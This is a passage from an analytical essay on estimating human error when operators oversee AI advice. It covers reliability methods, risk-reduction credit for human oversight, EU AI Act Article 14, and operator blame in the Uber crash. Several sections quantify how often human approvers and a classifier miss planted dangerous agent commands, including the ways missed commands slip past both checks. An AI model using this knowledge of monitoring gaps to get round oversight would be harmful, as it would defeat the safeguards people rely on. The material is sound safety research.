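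| AI wrong 10% of the time | 0.0600 | 0.0090 | 0.0690 |
| Operator catches 80% of AI errors | 0.0040 | 0.0098 | 0.0138 |
| Operator catches 10% of AI errors | 0.0180 | 0.0098 | 0.0278 |
| Operator overrides 0.1% of right advice | 0.0120 | 0.0010 | 0.0130 |
| Operator overrides 5% of right advice | 0.0120 | 0.0490 | 0.0610 |

Because 98% of the advice is right, raising the override rate by one percentage point adds as many errors as lowering the catch rate by 49 points. Designing only against automation bias could therefore increase total errors here, as it probably would have with the MRI readers.

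In the unchanged case, the operator prevents 0.008 errors and adds 0.0098, so the total would be slightly lower, at 0.02, if she always followed the AI's advice.

Whether the AI reduces the operator's errors depends on how often she would err without it. SPAR-H's starting error probability for a diagnosis without AI advice is 0.01, less than half the total in the example. Even a perfect AI would not bring the total below 0.01 at these catch and override rates, because the operator would still override 1% of its correct advice. But if the diagnosis is moderately complex and she is under high stress, SPAR-H doubles the unaided probability twice, to 0.04, and the AI then nearly halves her errors.

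That assumes the AI is still wrong only 2% of the time when the problem is hard. If the cases that are difficult for the operator are also unusual in the training data, the AI's error rate on them may be 10%, and the total becomes 0.069, which is worse than 0.04. The analyst therefore needs the AI's error rate in the accident scenario she is studying, rather than its average error rate.

The sum also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. An operator who starts backup cooling after the AI correctly reports a faulty sensor ruins a batch but hurts nobody, whereas one who ignores a correct report of a stuck valve lets the vessel overheat. A risk assessment of burst vessels should count only the second kind, so the figure of 0.0218 probably overstates the danger in this respect.

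Finally, each row of the table changes one number and holds the others fixed, but real operators' behavior changes with the AI's reliability. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment with the simulated engine display suggested that operators detect fewer failures when automation is consistently reliable. If halving the AI's error rate to 1% made the operator stop catching its errors altogether, the total would be 0.0199, hardly better than before.

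### Two decisions in a row

Dependence between errors affects the estimate more than any row of that table. Suppose the AI wrongly reports that a sensor is faulty, the operator accepts this, and 15 minutes later she has a second chance to notice the mistake when the AI reports on the vessel again. An analyst who treats the two occasions as independent would multiply 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.6 and get 0.00014.

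But the AI's second report uses the same data and model, so it is almost certainly wrong too. The operator has also already made up her mind. Under THERP's high dependence level, the probability that she misses the error again rises from 0.6 to (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The chance that the AI is wrong and she misses it both times is then 0.02 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.0096, about 67 times the first estimate. Most of the difference comes from the AI repeating its mistake, which THERP's dependence levels were not meant to describe because they concern people.

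### The dispute over dependence

Bye, who works for the Halden research project on human performance in Norway, thinks most modern methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) "can still be used", because they take the human as their starting point and he doubts that AI adds new failure modes of its own. He accepts that digital instruments and automation may create new failure modes that HRA has to include.

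Michael Hildebrandt, who works at the same institute as Bye, compiled the online notes in *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a knowledge base that draws on his own six reports. One summary, *Report 5*, concludes that all three methods he examined, SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA, need extending before analysts can use them for AI-assisted operation. He criticizes SPAR-H's dependence model most strongly. According to the page *SPAR-H*, the model links one action to the next, but the operator's error depends on whether the earlier action was correct, whether the AI was right, and how the operator responded to the AI. He considers this a fundamental limitation that adjusting parameters would not fix.

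The argument needs some correction. For a single decision, the operator's response to the AI is the outcome, not a condition, because following wrong advice is the error. The analyst needs only two conditions, "AI right" and "AI wrong", which a risk assessment can already handle. The analyst puts them on separate branches, as Hildebrandt's own notes suggest, and estimates an ordinary error probability on each. This changes the risk model around the HRA method but not the method itself, which supports Bye's position.

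Hildebrandt's argument is stronger when several decisions follow one another. An operator who recently caught an AI mistake is likely to be more alert and so less likely to miss the next one. THERP can represent this with its formulas for the second task after a success, which lower the error probability. But she is also more likely to reject good advice for the rest of the shift, and those formulas cannot raise an error probability after a success. Because a change in trust moves the two error rates in opposite directions, the extra "trust calibration" multiplier that Hildebrandt proposes for SPAR-H would not capture this effect either, unless the analyst applied the multiplier separately to each branch.

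The AI's accuracy may also depend on what the operator did. If she has opened the cooling valve slightly to test it, the AI receives unusual data and may misinterpret them. THERP's formulas do not account for machine errors that depend on the actions of the person supervising the machine.

Hildebrandt thinks IDHEAS-ECA would be the easiest method to extend because it has a "teamwork" function that already covers crew interaction, but the NRC's report has no function of that name. Its fifth function, interteam coordination, covers several teams working together, such as a control room and a field crew. The other four cover what an individual or a single team does, so an operator and her AI at one console would fall under those. The table of the five functions suggests that IDHEAS-ECA handles them well enough, so his preference may be right even though his reason is doubtful.

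*HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* sensibly recommends using ATHEANA first to find the dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how the operator's thinking fails in each, and finally SPAR-H to estimate the error probabilities. ATHEANA suits AI advice because a fluent but wrong diagnosis is close to a textbook error-forcing context. ATHEANA's formula also has the same form as the illustrative calculation, where 2% is the probability of the context and 60% is the probability of the unsafe action within it.

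Neither side has tested its position. Bye's paper sets out research questions and doesn't analyse a particular accident. Hildebrandt describes all the values in the notes as illustrative and says that, as of April 2026, no empirical data on AI advice in nuclear operations existed. In Hildebrandt's analysis, automation bias and the AI's reliability account for most of the uncertainty in the results, but because the inputs are made up, this mainly shows which values would be most worth measuring.

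Hildebrandt's conference paper of July 2026, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, discusses language models that help the analyst rather than the operator. He warns that a polished paragraph can hide a rating's lack of evidence, and proposes that the model produce small, checkable pieces of analysis instead. The warning seems justified. *From Checklists to Chatbots* reports that when a language model attempted an IDHEAS-ECA analysis, expert reviewers found that it mixed up concepts from different methods and left out required steps. An analyst who accepts such a draft is relying on faulty AI advice, which is the same kind of error she is supposed to estimate for operators.

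### Newer ways to model dependence

EMBRACE replaces the five levels with a formula that has a separate term for each reason one failure might lead to another. The terms include how similar the two procedures are, whether the first failure used up the time for the second task, and whether the same crew does both. If the same alarm prompts both tasks and nothing new appears, the method adds a penalty of 0.5, which extra time can reduce.

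The shared-alarm term comes closest to the AI problem. When the AI's summary prompts both of the operator's decisions, it acts as a single cue, although its wording may change slightly each time. Treating it as a single cue would make her second failure quite likely, as in the high-dependence example. But EMBRACE is designed for crews following written procedures, not crews taking advice from a machine, so this would extend the method.

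Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects in which the probability of each item depends on its direct causes. The Risk Institute (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a conference paper by Tingting Cheng, Marilia Ramos and Ali Mosleh that applies them to dependence between human actions. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) uses them for errors that people and machines produce together.

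A network can easily represent Hildebrandt's conditions and let the AI's errors depend on the operator's actions, but it needs many more numbers. With three yes-or-no conditions, the analyst has to supply eight error probabilities instead of one. If these are guesses, the network may not give a more accurate result than a cruder model, even though its structure is more accurate. It does show where the guesses are.

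### Operators with AI support in simulated control rooms

The most relevant experiments put people in a simulated control room with and without AI support. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants dealt with disturbances in a simulated formaldehyde plant, the same kind of process as in *Managing the unexpected*. Some had an AI that detected anomalies and recommended procedures with specific values for the situation. The researchers collected process data, eye movements, smartwatch readings and questionnaire answers.

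The AI improved performance and reduced workload, but its effect on participants' situational awareness is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an increase, while its introduction warns of a potential reduction and of over-reliance on the system. Both could be true if participants understood the problem the AI showed them but paid less attention to the rest of the plant, but that is a guess.

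Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. A 25% cut would lower SPAR-H's starting error probability for a diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.0075.

An analyst could not safely use that figure. It is an average improvement across cases in which the advice was right and cases in which it was wrong, and she needs a separate figure for each. The size of the improvement also depends on how often the support system was right in that experiment, which does not show how often a different system will be right in an accident.

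Cho and Lee give three reasons to expect more AI errors in a real plant than in a simulator. A diagnostic model may behave unpredictably in situations outside its training data, a faulty instrument can give it wrong readings, and simulator data differ from real plant data. Their remedy is a display that shows the operator several possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the reasons for each, whether the plant's readings match the conditions for starting the corresponding procedure, and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. The display addresses several weaknesses of a one-line diagnosis, but the paper covers only its design and implementation and reports no results from operators.

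*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the operator's error probability while the operator works. The system suggests procedure steps on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. One component simulates the operator's thinking to predict delays and confusion, and another uses a language model and concepts from IDHEAS-ECA to calculate the operator's current chance of error. If the combined risk is too high, the system restricts what the AI may do by itself and requires human approval.

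The operator's predicted mental load is one of the factors that raise the risk, so this rule could require her approval when she is predicted to be least able to give it. Restricting the AI is reasonable in that situation, but passing the decision to a second person or putting the plant in a safe state might be better than asking the same operator.

### Ships that sail themselves

Autonomous ships carry out most of a voyage by themselves while operators on shore watch and take over if necessary. In 2019 and 2020, Marilia Ramos, Ingrid Utne, Ali Mosleh and colleagues published analyses of how a ship and its operators could fail to avoid a collision. They modelled both the software and the people as gathering information, deciding and acting, and set out their tasks in parallel to show where one relied on the other. For example, the operator can decide to intervene only if the ship has sent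 her the other vessel's position.

This partly answers Hildebrandt's objection. Because the machine's tasks are in the same diagram as the person's, the diagram can show how a machine error leads directly to a human one, and how a late command from shore affects the ship's next decision. The papers identify where failures can happen but do not measure how often shore operators make errors. Few such ships are in commercial service, so operating records can't yet provide those rates.

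### Do laboratory rates transfer?

IDHEAS-ECA has the largest collection of human error data behind it, but Xing and colleagues explain that the NRC's staff worked with the data available in July 2019 and had to fill gaps with interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgement. They gave most weight to data that plants had collected systematically for HRA, and used other data, including laboratory studies, to adjust them. Data from 2019 or earlier cannot include evidence on operators who consult current language models. The NRC also names dependence and errors of commission as key gaps in the data, and these are the two topics an analyst of AI advice most needs to know about.

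Collecting the missing data is slow because the errors are rare. If 23 people, the size of one group in *Managing the unexpected*, all avoid a mistake, their true error probability could still be as high as 12%. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would have to give advice 5,000 times to produce 100 errors for operators to catch or miss.

Researchers therefore plant errors. In the medical trials, they often did so in half of the cases. Participants who see that many errors may become more suspicious than a plant operator who has had a year of good advice. People in simulators also expect something to happen. For both reasons, operators may catch fewer errors in real plants than laboratory catch rates suggest.

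Other differences suggest that operators would make fewer errors than study participants. Many participants are students, whereas licensed operators know their plant, follow written procedures and work in crews whose members can correct each other. EMBRACE lowers its error estimates to account for such correction. It is uncertain how much a crew helps when the AI is wrong, since everyone in the control room may be reading the same summary, and the teams in Skitka and Mosier's research did no better than individuals.

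Rates from other fields differ too much to show how often operators will catch bad AI advice. Readers in the British mammogram study caught a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, close to the 40% in the illustrative calculation, but Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. Using 14% instead of 40% raises the total in the example from 0.0218 to 0.027. Comparisons between two designs in the same experiment probably transfer better than the rates themselves, because the artificial conditions affect both designs.

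Human error estimates are highly uncertain even when the method starts from simulator data. For an error probability between 0.01 and 0.03, EMBRACE assumes that the true value could plausibly be four times higher or lower, so an estimate of 0.0218 would have a plausible range of about 0.005 to 0.09. Estimates for operators using AI advice should have an even wider range because they have no such data behind them.

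Until better data exist, an analyst can instead calculate what share of the AI's errors the operator must catch. If the plant can accept a total error probability of 0.01, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the operator overrides only 0.1% of its correct advice, then the operator must catch at least 55% of the AI's errors. Engineers can test this requirement with the plant's own crews in a simulator, although the test will only be as realistic as the errors they insert. If the crews catch only 40% of errors that were designed to be easy to spot, engineers can reject the design without knowing the exact human error probability.

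## How much risk reduction can be credited to human oversight?

Chemical companies have long had to estimate how much a person's response to a warning reduces a plant's risk. They often skip the detailed estimate and apply a cap, normally a tenfold reduction, and they give that credit only if the response meets strict conditions. People who check AI systems often don't meet those conditions, and in one large test their checks reduced risk by far less than that.

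### The tenfold cap

The cap comes from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation. Analysts estimate how often a dangerous chain of events begins, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. They count a safeguard only if it is an independent protection layer. Process Improvement Institute (2011), an American consultancy, says such a layer must be independent of the initial failure and of other layers, capable of stopping the accident, kept in working order, and proven to be as reliable as the analysts claim.

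Suppose again that the cooling valve sticks shut once in ten years and the emergency relief system fails 1% of the time. Without any credit for the operator, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If the company's target is once in 10,000 years, it needs another tenfold reduction. It can install a device that starts the backup cooling automatically, or claim that the operator will do so nine times out of ten. If it relies on the operator instead of installing the device, and she hardly ever starts the backup cooling, the vessel will burst almost ten times as often as the calculation predicts.

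According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim a failure rate of one in 100, but no better. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold risk reduction must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, the category that also covers automatic shutdown equipment.

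The Process Safety Leadership Group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 and exploded. The report limits the risk reduction credit to a factor of "at best 10" for any alarm that reaches the operator through the plant's ordinary control system. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies give human responses no credit.

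The figure of ten has some basis in data. William Bridges, the consultancy's president, cites 1983 estimates that a worker in a nuclear control room has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes to think, and 99% with 40 minutes (Bridges (2017), *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*). Those estimates are for trained staff responding to alarms, not people looking for mistakes in fluent advice.

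### What the person needs

The Process Safety Leadership Group treats a protection layer as complete only if it includes a means of detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and doing it in time. An instruction to "keep an eye on the AI" usually comes with a button for rejecting its output, which gives the operator a way to act but no way to detect the danger.

HSE expects a safety alarm to be obvious, distinct from other alarms, and visible for as long as it is active. An AI's mistakes normally trigger no alarm. A radiologist looking at a mammogram that the AI has left unmarked sees the same screen whether the breast is healthy or the AI has missed a cancer.

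Software agents that ask for approval give much the same signal for safe and dangerous actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports partly to problems with users' review of what the agent was doing. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a file named "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

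Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. Bridges usually wants the operator to finish within half the time the process takes to reach disaster. If the vessel would burst 30 minutes after the temperature passes its alarm limit, she has 15 minutes. He allows ten minutes for a diagnosis in a complex unit. With two minutes to notice the alarm and two to open the backup valve, she needs 14, so the layer passes. If she first spends five minutes following up the AI's diagnosis of a faulty sensor, she needs 19, and the layer fails even though she eventually reaches the right answer.

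When a person approves an agent's commands, the agent will wait as long as necessary, but she runs short of time because there are so many requests. Anyone claiming credit for her oversight would have to state how many requests she handles in an hour, much as HSE expects companies to state and verify the workload of operators who respond to safety alarms.

The operator also needs to know what to do. HSE asks for a written response to each safety alarm that is simple, obvious and always the same, and Bridges rules out any credit for diagnosing a novel fault. Checking an AI's output for unspecified errors is close to novel diagnosis. Designers can sometimes replace this open-ended check with a fixed rule, such as "when the AI reports a faulty temperature sensor, read the cooling flow, and start backup cooling if the flow is low". That rule covers only one kind of error, but the plant can train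 operators on it and measure how reliably they follow it.

Finally, the operator needs the authority to act. The Process Safety Leadership Group advises caution about claiming any credit where she may have to consult a supervisor before deciding. The same caution applies if she is free to overrule the AI but expects to be blamed for a ruined batch.

### Independence

In the simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a layer cannot count as a separate safeguard if it shares a part with whatever failed. If a tank gauge sticks, an alarm that relies on that gauge gets no credit. The operator's response to a separate high-level alarm could still get credit, because the stuck gauge does not affect that alarm.

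An AI that produces a wrong estimate of the plant's state is equivalent to the stuck gauge. None of its other output to the operator can be credited as a check on that error, but a cooling flow reading that the AI does not filter can be.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance on one worker checking another addresses a problem similar to human oversight of AI. The group tells analysts to ask why the checker would spot an error that the first worker missed. If both rely on the same wrong information, the check has no benefit.

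- A worker forgets to open a valve. The procedure calls for a check once the valve is open, so nobody asks the checker to look. Likewise, an AI that raises no alert gives the doctor no reason to examine the patient.
- A worker opens the wrong valve and tells the checker which valve to inspect. The checker confirms that it is open. Likewise, a reviewer who reads an AI's summary of a safety report can confirm that the conclusion follows from the summary, but not that the summary is true.

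When an AI selects which cases a person reviews, its selection limits how much oversight can reduce risk, however good the reviewer is. Suppose an AI refers the cases it is least sure of to a person and decides the rest alone, and the referred cases contain 60 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of those 60 errors, 46 of the original 100 remain, so the risk falls by a factor of about 2.2. Catching 90% of all 100 errors would have reduced it by a factor of ten. Having the reviewer also check a random sample of the other cases would give an estimate of how many errors the AI makes there, but would catch only the errors in the sample.

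Checking can also make the person whose work is checked less careful, because he expects someone else to catch his errors. An AI's developers might similarly release a weaker system because they expect a person to check its output, although the AI itself won't become less careful.

The group advises analysts to claim no risk reduction from checking when they are in doubt.

### The testers as a second layer

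In Anthropic's study with planted commands, testers and an AI classifier each judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published enough figures to reconstruct how often the two agreed, and from that to calculate what a human check adds to an automatic one.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
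| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose the testers are a second layer behind the classifier. The classifier allows 116 dangerous commands and the testers refuse 6, so 110 get through and the testers have removed about 5% of the remaining risk. A layer that justified the usual tenfold credit would have removed about 90% and let roughly 12 commands through.

Most of the shortfall arises because the testers refused few dangerous commands of any kind. They refused 13.6% overall, so if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than 6. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. Dependence therefore explains only about ten of the 110 dangerous commands that both missed. Independent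 evidence would not have been enough if the testers had gone on approving most of what they saw.

The result is very different when the classifier checks the commands that the testers approve. Of the 910 dangerous commands they approve, it blocks 800 and lets 110 through. This is a reduction by a factor of about 8, close to what process engineers would credit to a person.

The 5% figure is based on six commands, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it planted, and if there were only a few, the uncertainty is larger. The testers also worked in a practice environment, which is another reason for caution.

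The testers weren't a second layer in practice either, because they judged requests without knowing what the classifier had decided. Reviewers might look more closely if they saw only the few requests a classifier referred to them, or less closely if they knew it had already approved a command. The study doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

Above all, the testers had almost none of the conditions that justify crediting human oversight with risk reduction in a chemical plant. Nothing marked the dangerous prompt as different, and they had no set response to practise. The study is therefore good evidence against crediting an ordinary approval prompt, but weak evidence about how well people could oversee a system in a better-designed role.

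*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on the design of approval requests. People shown a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. With the most informative design, which organised the facts around the action's consequences, they approved 29 of 120. Treated as a protection layer, human approval would have a risk reduction factor of 1.8 with the conventional prompt and about 4 with the most informative design.

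Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts led to 39 unsafe approvals, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Half of the requests were unsafe, a much higher share than real users would see, so people would probably catch a smaller share of them in daily work. Even under these favourable conditions, the best design missed about one unsafe request in four, more than twice the failure rate accepted in LOPA.

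### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight for many AI systems without saying how much protection it must provide. The requirement, in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires the companies that develop or sell these systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

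Providers must enable the people who do the overseeing to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

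The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They match some of the process industry's conditions for crediting human oversight, especially the authority to act. But the article sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many cases one person handles and no minimum share of AI errors that person must catch. Apart from one rule on biometrics, it doesn't require a check that is independent of the AI's own evidence.

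The AI Act's wording on automation bias calls for awareness, which did not prevent serious errors among the trained physicians in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the hospital, not the AI's supplier, decides how many scans a radiologist reads per hour. The Act separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

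The rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before the deployer acts on it. This comes closest to the process industry's idea of independence, but two people looking at the same pair of photographs can make the same mistake. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

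Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

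Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed the postponement. A standard could go further than Article 14 and require providers to measure how many of the AI's errors overseers catch. If it requires only training and a stop button, a company could comply without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors.

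### Does mandated oversight protect weak systems?

Ben Green made the best-known case against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people cannot do what most of these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and override good advice without being able to tell the two apart.

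Green also argues that oversight rules make matters worse by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency that wants to use a questionable risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The rule gives the public a false sense of security, while the algorithm's faults remain. He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

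Defenders of human oversight mostly accept the evidence that people often fail at it, but not that it must fail. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires an overseer with enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes that institutions expect overseers to be unreliable and build in checks on them. He also distinguishes oversight in which a person's decision is part of the process from oversight in which the person only corrects the AI, because the two need different improvements.

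Green and his critics are closer than they first appear. Green asks for evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it, and his critics list the conditions it needs to work. They differ on whether organisations will meet those conditions once a law has given them credit for trying. Green's position seems stronger to me, because listing conditions protects nobody unless someone tests whether they are met. His critics are right that much of the evidence comes from people with little time, poor information or no independent view, and so cannot show what a well-designed role would achieve.

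In process safety, a company can avoid false reassurance by employing a human overseer but giving her no credit in its risk calculation. Anthropic's testers caught six commands that the classifier had allowed. That helped, but it would be a mistake to accept a more dangerous system because testers were there. Green's objection still applies outside engineering, because government agencies that adopt risk scores rarely do a risk calculation from which they could remove the credit for human oversight.

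### Evidence for a credit

Process companies can test their operators with drills. Bridges describes three sites where supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm, often with little warning, and timed their response. Every operator responded correctly within the time allowed. But the operators learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test whether they would notice one.

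The main task of someone overseeing an AI is to notice its errors, so a useful drill would plant errors in the AI's output, as Stein proposes for nuclear reviewers, and count how many the overseer catches. The errors should resemble ones the AI has actually made, including missing alerts. If an automatic check comes first, the drill should measure the overseer's catch rate on errors that the check would miss. In Anthropic's study, counting only those errors lowers the testers' catch rate from 14% to 5%.

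A small sample of cases can be enough for testing. In Bridges's example, a plant has 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response, or 2,600 combinations, and tests a random sample of 131 each year. If eight or more responses fail, the plant loses the credit for all the responses. Operators who fail one time in ten would pass this test only about 4% of the time. Because a real emergency is more stressful than a drill, Bridges would double the observed error rate, so four failures would be enough to lose the credit.

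A test would need at least about 29 planted errors, with none missed, to support crediting an overseer with a tenfold risk reduction. Someone who misses one error in ten would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. If the overseer reviews 100 cases a day and one contains a planted error, the test takes about six working weeks. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but might make her more alert than usual. If she misses one, the test would have to be longer, but she could still pass.

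The human overseer should face these errors under her real workload, including late in a shift, because Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

Sampling also relies on all qualified operators being about equally good. Bridges defends this assumption for trained plant staff, but it looks less safe for people who judge an AI's advice, since participants in the car-price experiment differed widely. A company would need results for each person, or a sample large enough to show how much people differ.

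The test result also becomes outdated. American nuclear operators must demonstrate their responses every year, but an overseer's catch rate could fall in less than a year if the AI is nearly always right. A new version of the AI may make different errors, so the test must be repeated after each update. The company should also record how often the overseer rejects correct output, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

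Under Bridges's rules, a human response that fails more than one time in ten gets no risk reduction credit. A check that catches three errors in four would probably still be worth having, but the company would have to meet its safety target by other means, such as limiting what the AI can do or adding an automatic interlock that doesn't use the AI's data.

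## Who is blamed when a human supervisor fails to stop a machine?

A company can calculate risk without counting on its human overseer to prevent accidents, and still hold her responsible when she fails to prevent one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

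### Elish's argument

Her two main cases are the crash of Air France 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission recommended better control room design but wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

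Elish thinks human supervisors are blamed because automation spreads control among many people while responsibility stays with one. An autopilot may fly most of a journey, yet US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification adds to this mismatch because regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

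Elish considers the term more than a new word for a scapegoat because nobody has to intend this. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians had no way to notice the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they could see that something was wrong.

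She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. She also writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, and does not cover legal liability. The official inquiries into both of the main accidents she discusses recorded design causes, so the distortion was greater in the headlines than in the investigators' findings.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Elish discusses the crash but wrote before the investigation ended. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full sequence of events.

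| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
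| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

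Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If hard braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by a British research centre, the standard car also avoided a test dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

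The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, which should have worried its managers. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. In autumn 2017 it also removed the second person from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

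After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which by law does not assign blame, investigated the crash. It named safety operator Rafaela Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

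In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. They announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's staff while a show played, according to Fox News, but the NTSB attributed the distraction to her personal phone.

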